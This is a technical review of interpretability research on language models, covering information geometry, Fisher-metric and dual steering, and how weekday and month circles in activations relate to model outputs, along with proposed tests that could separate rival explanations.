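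*The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates Chentsov's theorem in terms of *sufficient statistics*, summaries of data that preserve all the information about the quantity of interest. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) argues that some versions of the theorem require too much invariance for exponential families, which include softmax distributions such as next-token probabilities, and proposes a narrower condition. The Fisher metric does not encode which tokens are similar, so any calendar order has to come from the probabilities.

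Pulling the Fisher metric back to activations, as described earlier, gives a length that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If *G* is the pulled-back metric, the change from *h* to *Ah* turns it into *A*⁻ᵀ*GA*⁻¹. A step δ becomes *A*δ, and its squared length is

(*A*δ)ᵀ *A*⁻ᵀ*GA*⁻¹ (*A*δ) = δᵀ*G*δ.

In the ellipse example, a step along the stretched axis is ten times as long in the new coordinates but has the same effect on the outputs, so its pulled-back length doesn't change.

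Wurgaft and colleagues and Oozeer and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to *G*. This makes the result depend on the network's coordinates, because the added term measures ordinary distance in those coordinates. Picozzi tested the effect on steering directions in Pythia-410M, a small open model. When the added term changed along with the coordinates, the recommended direction stayed the same to within rounding error. When Picozzi used a fresh identity matrix in the new coordinates, the direction changed by a median of 123 percent of its length.

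### Ten models with similar outputs and less similar activations

Picozzi also measured how closely these two kinds of geometry agree between models. The ten models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and included transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks. Picozzi gave each model the openings of 200 Wikipedia sentences and computed the Fisher–Rao distance between the model's next-token distributions for every pair of openings, then checked whether the distances from different models ranked the pairs in the same order.

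The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. When Picozzi used cosine distances between activations instead, the correlation was 0.62 for a middle layer and 0.61 for the last layer. A simple predictor based on short word sequences explained at most 2 percent of the output agreement.

The size of the gap between outputs and activations depends on how one compares the spaces. On another set of 160 prompts, built from templates, the agreement between the models' distances was 0.94 for outputs and 0.76 for activations. Centred kernel alignment, which compares tables of inner products, gave 0.98 and 0.94, and the share of nearest neighbours in common was 0.78 and 0.71. The choice of output metric mattered less, with agreement of 0.95 for Fisher–Rao distances and 0.89 for ordinary distances between probabilities. Chentsov's theorem is a reason to prefer the Fisher metric, but the models'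 agreement does not depend on using it.

To check the argument about coordinates, Picozzi applied random invertible maps to the middle-layer activations. With maps that stretched some directions 1,000 times as much as others, the agreement between cosine distances dropped by 28 percent. The output agreement stayed constant because the outputs had not changed.

Good prediction explains at least part of the high output agreement. Let ε be a model's average KL divergence from the language's true next-token distribution. Measure the distance between two outputs as the straight-line distance between their square-root probabilities, which is at most 1.41. Picozzi proves that, for two models A and B with the same vocabulary, the mean squared difference between A's and B's distances is at most 4(ε_A + ε_B). If ε is 0.01 for both models, the distances typically differ by no more than 0.28. Two models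 that predict the same language almost perfectly must therefore have almost the same output geometry. No such theorem holds for activation distances, so even their agreement of 0.62 needs an explanation.

Activations agree less between models (0.62) than outputs do (0.88), so in at least some models, activation distances do not perfectly match output distances. If every model's activations ranked the pairs of openings exactly as its outputs did, the two figures would be equal. This result concerns cosine distances between unrelated sentences. The distances could still match for a single concept such as weekdays, measured along a curve. But a result from one model and one distance measure cannot be assumed to hold for other models with similar outputs.

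The pulled-back metric is more dependable for predicting the effects of small interventions. Across 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, the measured change in output was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted change, with a median of 1.00. Picozzi then steered models towards chosen answers in many small steps, recalculating the direction after each one. For the same gain, the total KL divergence was 11 to 127 times lower with steps based on the Fisher metric than with steps along the ordinary gradient. These results show that measuring activations by their effect on outputs is useful, whether or not ordinary distances match.

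### Two kinds of straight line

At the final layer, the link between activations and outputs is simple enough to work out in full. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, some of whom also worked on the animal and mammal hierarchies, describe two coordinate systems for the same output distribution. The *primal coordinates* are the final activation λ itself. The *dual coordinates* are the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities that λ produces:

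φ(λ) = Σ P(*y* | λ) · *g*(*y*).

A straight line in one system is generally curved in the other. At the midpoint of a primal line, token probabilities are proportional to √(*pᵢqᵢ*), the rule assumed earlier for linear steering from Monday to Friday. This rule favours tokens that are plausible at both ends, and it is exact at the final layer. A dual line corresponds to mixing the two distributions, so at its midpoint each token has the average of its two probabilities, or as close to this as the model can get, measured by KL divergence.

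Park and colleagues demonstrate the difference with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. The primal midpoint between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" favours pictures of a black-and-white dog, while the dual midpoint splits the probability between pictures of a black dog and pictures of a white dog.

For the idealised weekday outputs, with 26 percent of the probability on other tokens, the midpoints between Monday and Friday are as follows.

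| Token | Primal midpoint | Dual midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12% | 33% |
| Friday | 12% | 33% |
| Wednesday | 1% | 0.4% |
| Not a weekday | 64% | 26% |

The dual line avoids the surge in unrelated tokens, but neither line passes through Wednesday, so the route through the days in between is not straight in either of the natural coordinate systems for outputs. That route comes from the behaviour manifold the researchers fitted.

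Park and colleagues use the dual coordinates for steering. They start from a linear probe, here a vector β whose product with the activation predicts the probability of a concept, such as a female rather than a male word. Instead of adding β to the activation, *dual steering* adds it to the dual coordinates:

φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + *t*β.

Many different activations can give the concept the same probability. Park and colleagues prove that, for any chosen probability, dual steering finds the activation whose output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original. At that minimum, moving in any direction that keeps the probe's reading constant leaves the divergence unchanged to first order. This is only possible if the change in the dual coordinates is parallel to β.

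They also prove a stronger guarantee for concepts that divide tokens into pairs. Suppose that after "He is my", a model gives "father" 40 percent, "uncle" 20 percent and "friend" 40 percent. An ideal intervention that moves 90 percent of the probability on gendered words to the female ones would give "mother" 36 percent and "father" 4 percent, give "aunt" 18 percent and "uncle" 2 percent, and leave "friend" at 40 percent. If the model's distributions always split in this way, with the same ratio in every pair, dual steering changes the concept while changing everything else as little as possible.

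Unlike ordinary distances, dual steering does not depend on the coordinates used for the activations. If the final activations λ become *A*λ, the unembedding vectors, the dual coordinates and the probe are all multiplied by *A*⁻ᵀ, so dual steering leads to the same outputs. Adding the probe to the activation does not, because the activation is multiplied by *A* and the probe by *A*⁻ᵀ. In the stretched example, the activation grows tenfold along one axis while the probe shrinks tenfold.

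The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The probe must give the exact probability of the concept at every activation, which Park and colleagues call "a stringent requirement". The dual coordinates are also limited to averages of unembedding vectors, so some values of *t* have no matching activation. In practice, they take small steps Δλ by solving

(Cov[*g* | λ] + α*I*) Δλ ∝ β,

where Cov[*g* | λ] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current probabilities. This covariance is the Fisher metric in final-layer coordinates, so the method resembles *FishBack*. The term α*I* keeps the equation solvable when almost all the probability is on a few tokens, but it brings back some dependence on the coordinates.

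Dual steering was tested on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, with concepts such as the change from "maintain" to "maintains" or from English to French. Dual steering and adding the probe directly both reached the target, but dual steering generally preserved unrelated predictions better. Direct addition sometimes worked almost as well, particularly when the probe was the difference between two average activations. Like *FishBack*, dual steering uses no activation manifold, so its success is not evidence for a shared shape.

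### What could make the distances match

If outputs don't determine the distances between activations, any match between the two must have another cause. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. The hidden activation is *W*₁*x*, and the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For a task that assigns items to places in a hierarchy, they found a perfect solution in which the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

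Braun and colleagues prove that the perfect solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights all have the same distances between hidden activations and differ only by rotations and reflections. Robustness to noise in the weights restricts the hidden activations in the same way, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not.

A two-layer network with one weight per layer shows why. Suppose the two weights must multiply to 1. Their squares add up to 2 if both weights are 1, but to 100.01 if the weights are 10 and 0.1, which is the tenfold stretch and its reversal. Small random errors in the weights cause a squared output error proportional to this sum, so that error is about 50 times as large in the stretched network. Developers often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, which would discourage such a stretch.

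With small weights, the hidden layer reflects the task, but hidden distances still aren't proportional to output distances. Suppose a network with two layers has to amplify one input direction ninefold and leave another unchanged, and the inputs vary equally in both. The smallest weights divide the amplification evenly between the layers, so the hidden activations vary three times as much in the first direction as in the second, while the outputs vary nine times as much.

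Braun and colleagues found the same principles in simulations of nonlinear networks, though a 32-layer language model is far more complicated. If ordinary activation distances in such a model match its output distances, this property of the trained network needs explaining, because other networks could give the same outputs without the two sets of distances matching.

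## Rival explanations and the results each predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the model reasons over the geometry of a concept, and that this geometry constrains its outputs. Under this coordinate hypothesis, some layers write a position on the weekday circle into the activation, and later layers read that position to produce the answer. The hypothesis fits the matching distances and the steering results, but other explanations fit much of the same evidence. The shapes of the activations and the output behaviour could both come from the statistics of the training text. The match between them could be a side effect of measuring so close to the output, or of drawing a smooth curve through separate regions. Linear steering could fail simply because it gives the model activations unlike any it normally produces.

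### Addition happens before the circle appears

In a stronger version of the coordinate hypothesis, the model also does its arithmetic on the circle. To add four days to Monday, it would turn four sevenths of a full circle and arrive at Friday. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, including Wurgaft, tested this version in Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) and found that the model does the arithmetic another way.

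They first located where the model combines the two parts of a question. For each part, they trained a small subspace of the activation so that copying its contents from one question to another changes the answer predictably. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. These swaps worked more than 95 percent of the time for weekdays, months and hours just before the feedforward part of layer 18, which processes each token position separately. Immediately after this part, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work.

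At this point, the model holds a sum rather than a month. August is month 8, so "six months after August" gives 14. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of this question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers like 114, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never gave a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model gave different numbers for them.

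The model stores the sum as positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. It computes the sum mostly with 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's feedforward part. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86 percent. Directions learned from plain addition could also steer the answers to weekday and month questions, but only when the change was ten times larger than normal.

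The calendar circle appears later at the position where the model gives its answer. Probes could not reliably find it there until layers 22 to 25, but they used only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a fainter circle in earlier layers. Still, there is strong evidence that Llama does not add days by moving around a weekday circle. The remaining part of the coordinate hypothesis is that the model converts the sum into a position on the circle and reads the answer from there. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it makes this conversion.

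Their results also suggest that the circular order in the outputs could partly reflect imprecise addition. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. Small errors in the sum will favour adjacent months or days even if the model does not represent them as similar. If so, the model should spread the probability on wrong answers differently for questions that have the same correct answer but different sums. Researchers could check this using the original 49 weekday questions.

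### Two shapes from the same text

Ordinary text reflects the calendar order of the months. A model could learn from this to arrange both its activations and its answers in that order, without the answers depending on how the activations are arranged.

A theorem by Modell and colleagues shows how distances could match in this case. They assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby activations depends only on the distance between the values they represent. Path lengths along the activation manifold are then proportional to the lengths of the corresponding paths through the concept. If path lengths along the behaviour manifold were also proportional to distances on the calendar, they would be proportional to those along the activation manifold, whatever the causal link between the two manifolds.

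Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why a cycle in the text produces a circle. They start from word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from how often words occur near each other. The relevant quantity for words *i* and *j* is approximately

*Mᵢⱼ* = ln( *Pᵢⱼ* / (*Pᵢ Pⱼ*) ),

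where *Pᵢⱼ* is the probability of finding the two words together, and *Pᵢ* and *Pⱼ* are their individual probabilities. *M* is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The embedding models learn the eigenvectors of this table with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that multiplication by *M* only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

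Now suppose that the entry for two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are. Call it *c*(*d*) for days *d* steps apart. Replacing every day with the next one leaves the table unchanged, and this symmetry forces the eigenvectors to be waves. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave that completes *k* cycles per week gives

Σⱼ *c*(*i* − *j*) cos(2π*kj*/7) = λₖ cos(2π*ki*/7), where λₖ = Σ *c*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/7).

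To see why, write *j* as *i* − *d* and expand the cosine. The sine terms cancel because *c*(*d*) = *c*(−*d*). The sine wave with the same *k* has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. Up to a constant factor, the pair with one cycle per week gives day *j* the coordinates

√λ₁ · ( cos(2π*j*/7), sin(2π*j*/7) ),

which trace a circle in calendar order.

For example, let *c* be 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. The eigenvalues for one, two and three cycles per week are 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30. The circle then accounts for 62 percent of the spread between the days, and the faster waves for the rest. The faster waves also explain why a ring that looks flat in two dimensions can weave up and down in a third, as the weekday ring in Mistral 7B does.

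Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months and historical years, both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in language models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the argument to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026). For example, statistics with the symmetry of a sphere lead to a spherical arrangement. They used this result to explain how language models represent objects in the night sky.

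The circle does not depend on the month names appearing near each other. When Karkada and colleagues removed every count of two months occurring together from the Wikipedia table, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Words such as "ski" occur more often with some months than with others, and there are enough of these seasonal words to replace the missing information. Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months recovered the order, but adding the numbers "one" to "seventeen" did not.

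However, statistics produce a circle only when the network is also under pressure to compress. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With 10,000 common words from Wikipedia squeezed into 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. Sharing directions between related words helps because "December" then contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". But in a toy version with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the circle appeared only when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, a nonlinear network arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each its own direction. Pressure to compress is plausible in Llama, which has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations.

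These studies explain the shape of activations well but explain much less about outputs. Steering an activation around its ring moves the model's answers through the week in order, which should not happen if the activation and output shapes had formed separately. Models also build grids and rings from a prompt, which is evidence against the match between the shapes being learned entirely in training. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that text statistics shape the activations and argue that the outputs depend on the resulting geometry. On that view, the coordinate hypothesis explains how the model uses the circle that text statistics produce.

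In Karkada and colleagues' own results, a language model's month activations became more circular from layer to layer when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. A fixed table of word counts cannot explain this change, so the model must use context to build or refine the circle.

### A match produced near the output

Only a few layers remain after layer 28, and the activation at the last token is already turning into a prediction of the next word. The match between activations and outputs may therefore come from how the model converts activations into probabilities.

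Suppose the unembedding vectors of the seven days lie evenly around a flat circle, perhaps because of the text statistics just described, and the final activation points towards Friday's vector. Thursday's and Saturday's vectors point in similar directions, so these days get the next-highest scores, and the outputs follow calendar order even if no earlier layer has used the circle. Under this simple explanation, if Friday gets 90 percent of the probability and each neighbour 4 percent, each day two steps away should get only about 0.004 percent. Much larger probabilities in the answers to single questions would mean that a flat circle of unembedding vectors is not the whole explanation.

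Steering at layer 28 cannot rule out this kind of match, because an activation placed at Friday's position shortly before the output should produce "Friday" whether or not the model used the circle earlier. But being close to the output does not guarantee that distances match, since the last layers can stretch or shrink activation space without changing the answers.

The natural test is a layer sweep, which repeats the comparison and the steering at every layer. Wurgaft and colleagues do not report one. The match should be weaker in earlier layers if it comes from the final conversion to probabilities. If the model instead computes its answer from the circle, the match should appear as soon as the circle does and then stay roughly constant.

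Two studies cover parts of a layer sweep. Feucht and colleagues could swap the answer after layer 18 but found the circle only from layers 22 to 25, so for several layers the model has an answer without a detectable circle. Gupta and colleagues found that steering along the weekday curve also began to work at layer 18 and became more successful towards the end of the network. This gradual improvement favours the readout explanation. However, they injected the same kind of shift at every layer, and a shift at an earlier layer passes through more layers that could override it.

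A sweep based only on centroids could be misleading. If Monday counts as 1, each day except Monday is the answer for two sums in Wurgaft and colleagues' 49 questions. The following calculation does not come from any of the studies. It assumes that the activation contains only the sum, as a position on a circle with period 10, so each unit of the sum is 36 degrees. The last column gives the direction of the average position for each day.

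| Answer | Sums, with number of questions | Direction of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 (7) | 288° |
| Tuesday | 2 (1), 9 (6) | 333° |
| Wednesday | 3 (2), 10 (5) | 23° |
| Thursday | 4 (3), 11 (4) | 79° |
| Friday | 5 (4), 12 (3) | 137° |
| Saturday | 6 (5), 13 (2) | 193° |
| Sunday | 7 (6), 14 (1) | 243° |

The averages form a ring in calendar order, with neighbouring days 45 to 58 degrees apart, although nothing in the individual activations repeats every seven days. The ring arises because the mix of low and high sums changes gradually from day to day. A ring of averages at layer 18 would therefore not show that the model already has a weekday coordinate there, so a sweep should check whether questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 5 and 12 for Friday, have similar activations. The changing mix of sums does not account for the circle at layer 28, because Feucht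 and colleagues' probes find it in individual questions in late layers.

### Separate regions joined by a curve

If Llama has seven separate weekday states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, manifold steering might work because its path from Monday to Friday passes through the states for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, regardless of what lies between those states.

One way to test this is to steer along straight segments from each centroid to the next. If only visiting the centroids matters, the segmented path should do as well as the smooth curve. For seven days spaced evenly around a flat circle of radius 1, a segment between neighbours is never more than 0.10 from the arc, so the coordinate hypothesis also predicts only a small difference. A tie would therefore not refute the coordinate hypothesis, but it would show that linear steering with a stop at each day is enough to produce manifold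 steering's advantage. The comparison would be more informative if the actual curve bends sharply between centroids.

A stronger test would be to fit the curve without Wednesday, set the model's activation to the point on the curve where Wednesday should be, and check whether the model answers "Wednesday". On the same flat circle, a periodic spline through the other six days passes 0.05 from Wednesday's true position, whereas the midpoint between Tuesday and Thursday misses it by 0.38. The spline should therefore come much closer than the midpoint if the days lie on a smooth curve, but there is no reason to expect it to come close if the centroids are scattered and the spline merely connects them. Researchers can measure the distance from existing activations and need to run the model again only to check its answer.

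A successful result would support a meaningful arrangement but not necessarily a continuous coordinate. Seven separate states can also sit evenly around a circle, as Gupta and colleagues think they do, and six of them would then predict the position of the seventh. To establish a continuous coordinate, one would also need to know whether the outputs change gradually between one state and the next.

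The test is harder for ages, where the odd-even neurons suggest a specific reason the fit could fail. Suppose the activations still contain a component that is +1 for even ages and −1 for odd ones. Because 46 and 48 are both even, a cubic curve through 45, 46, 48 and 49, with 47 left out, would give this component a value of about +1.7 at 47, where the true value is −1. Steering to that point on the curve might then produce 46 or 48. This failure would mean that the activation encodes age through several features, including parity, rather than through one smooth coordinate. Feucht and colleagues found the odd-even feature at layer 18, and it may be much weaker by layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues report neither a segmented path nor a left-out value.

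There is more general evidence for separate regions. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for places where a model's layers pull different activations together. They took an activation *x* from ordinary text and drew a circle through it,

γ(θ) = ‖*x*‖ · ( *x̂* cos θ + *u* sin θ ),

where *x̂* is the direction of *x*, and *u* is a direction at right angles to it. They sent every point on the circle through several layers and measured how fast the result moved as θ changed. Slow movement means that the layers squeeze nearby activations together, and fast movement means that they spread them apart.

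Natural activations lay in regions of slow movement, which the researchers call *attracting basins*. On a circle through two natural activations, a stretch of fast movement, or barrier, usually separated them. Artificial activations with the same overall statistics generally shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from artificial pairs with scores between 0.94 and 0.996 across models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

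Basins also affect behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusing and complying had separate basins, and moving the activation into the refusal basin at a single token made the model refuse a harmless question. English, Chinese and Greek also had separate basins. To make Llama switch from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the strength of each intervention so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text that they had not used for tuning, 6.6 percent of tokens were non-Chinese with this method, compared with 8.2 percent with the best fixed strength.

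If weekdays have basins too, outputs should stay nearly constant around each day and change quickly between days. Gupta and colleagues saw this pattern when they steered at layer 2, but saw smoother changes when they steered at layer 28. The changes at layer 28 may be smoother only because few layers remain to pull an activation into a basin. In that case, they would be weak evidence for a continuous coordinate.

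But Finlayson and colleagues tested pairs of activations from random text, and they expect more complicated results for very similar activations, which may lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Weekday answers to questions with the same wording are far more alike than two random words. One could test this for weekdays by drawing the same kind of circle through Monday's and Tuesday's activations at layer 28. A barrier between them would favour separate regions, while steady movement would favour a coordinate.

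### Straight lines that leave the natural range

Fourth, linear steering may do worse because the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through a part of activation space where the model has no natural activations. That alone could make the outputs strange, regardless of the order of the days.

Causal interventions often produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen with a simple example. Suppose all natural activations of one class lie within a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin. If an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*), the result is (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc at a distance of √2 · *r* from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape. They also found that three common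 methods, including one that adds the difference between two averages, shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

A shift in activations is harmless to claims about the output if it lies in directions that the remaining layers ignore. It is harmful if it activates parts of the network that natural inputs would not use. Those parts can produce the expected answer, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism the model does not normally use. Whether a shift matters depends on the claim the researchers want to make.

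Manifold steering can also cause such shifts. When the concept is age, its injection rule combines parts of different activations, much as the example above combines coordinates from two points. Even when the concept is weekdays, the points between the centroids may be unlike any natural activation.

Wurgaft and colleagues also blame the departure from the activation manifold, so the disagreement is only about whether position on the circle matters beyond the distance from natural activations. Following the curve changes both the position and the distance, so the published comparison cannot separate their effects.

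Steering through the centroids in shuffled order, for example from Monday to Thursday to Tuesday, could help distinguish these explanations. Every centroid on the route is natural, but the route repeatedly crosses the ring. If only the distance from natural activations matters, the outputs should be no stranger than on any other route that is equally far from them. If the coordinate matters, crossing from Monday to Thursday should make the outputs stranger than on those other routes.

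A fair comparison requires midpoints that are equally far from their nearest day. On a flat circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.81 from the nearest day, but the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is only 0.43 away. Moving the second midpoint 0.68 out of the plane of the circle increases its distance to 0.81 while keeping it halfway between Monday and Tuesday. The coordinate hypothesis predicts that the model will mostly answer with one of those two days at this point, while the unnatural-activation explanation predicts equally strange outputs at both midpoints. The move should follow a direction along which natural activations vary, because a random direction may have little effect on later layers.

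A search for a pullback path over all 4,096 dimensions, instead of 32 components, could find activations that reproduce the target probabilities through parts of the network that natural inputs do not use. If the path it found still followed the curve in the directions that affect the output, the evidence for the coordinate hypothesis would be much stronger.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any account

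Another, more general objection applies to claims about what a network computes. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers look for a map between the algorithm's variables and parts of the activations. They change a variable through the map and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can match any algorithm for its task perfectly. The main conditions are that different inputs give different activations and that the activations can lead to every possible output.

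The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which the model must, for example, complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100 percent accuracy under such interventions. Small trained models that could not do the task also seemed to follow the algorithm. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score, so the complexity of the map provides information beyond the score. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

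The objection does not undermine Feucht and colleagues' main result in the same way, because they used linear maps into small subspaces, and directions they learned from plain addition also worked on months and weekdays.

The objection matters more for Wurgaft and colleagues because their curved coordinate is a nonlinear map. They reply that fitting the manifold to natural activations helps to rule out meaningless solutions. The fit does restrict the map, since nobody trained the spline to produce the right answers, but only loosely, since there are only seven weekdays. Testing the curve on a value left out of the fit would restrict it more. Running the whole procedure on a network with random weights would show which results can arise without learned structure.

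### Predictions of each explanation

In the table, an asterisk marks a prediction worked out for this report rather than taken from one of the studies. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction. The row for text statistics gives the strict version of that explanation, in which activations and outputs formed separately. The last row concerns the weekday task. "Not in the main study" means Wurgaft and colleagues do not report the test.

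| Explanation | Layer sweep | Left-out value | Segmented path | Shuffled order | Full-space pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads its answer from the circle | Match appears with the circle, then holds* | Recovered* | Almost as good as the curve* | Crossing the ring does extra damage* | Returns to the curve where the output depends on it* |
| Text statistics shape both separately | – | Lies near the curve, but steering there has no ordered effect* | No ordered effect* | No ordered effect* | Unrelated to the curve* |
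| The match comes from the readout | Match fades in earlier layers* | – | – | – | – |
| Separate regions joined by a curve | – | Not recovered, unless the regions are evenly arranged* | As good as the curve* | Visits the days in the shuffled order, with jumps* | Visits the same regions by any route* |
| Straight lines leave the natural range | – | – | Almost as good as the curve* | Damage depends only on distance from natural activations* | May leave the natural range* |
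| Has anyone run it? | In part: Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle, and Gupta and colleagues steered at different layers | Not in the main study | Not in the main study | Not in the main study | In part: Wurgaft and colleagues searched 32 components, and Oozeer and colleagues used the exact metric without measuring the distance to the curve |
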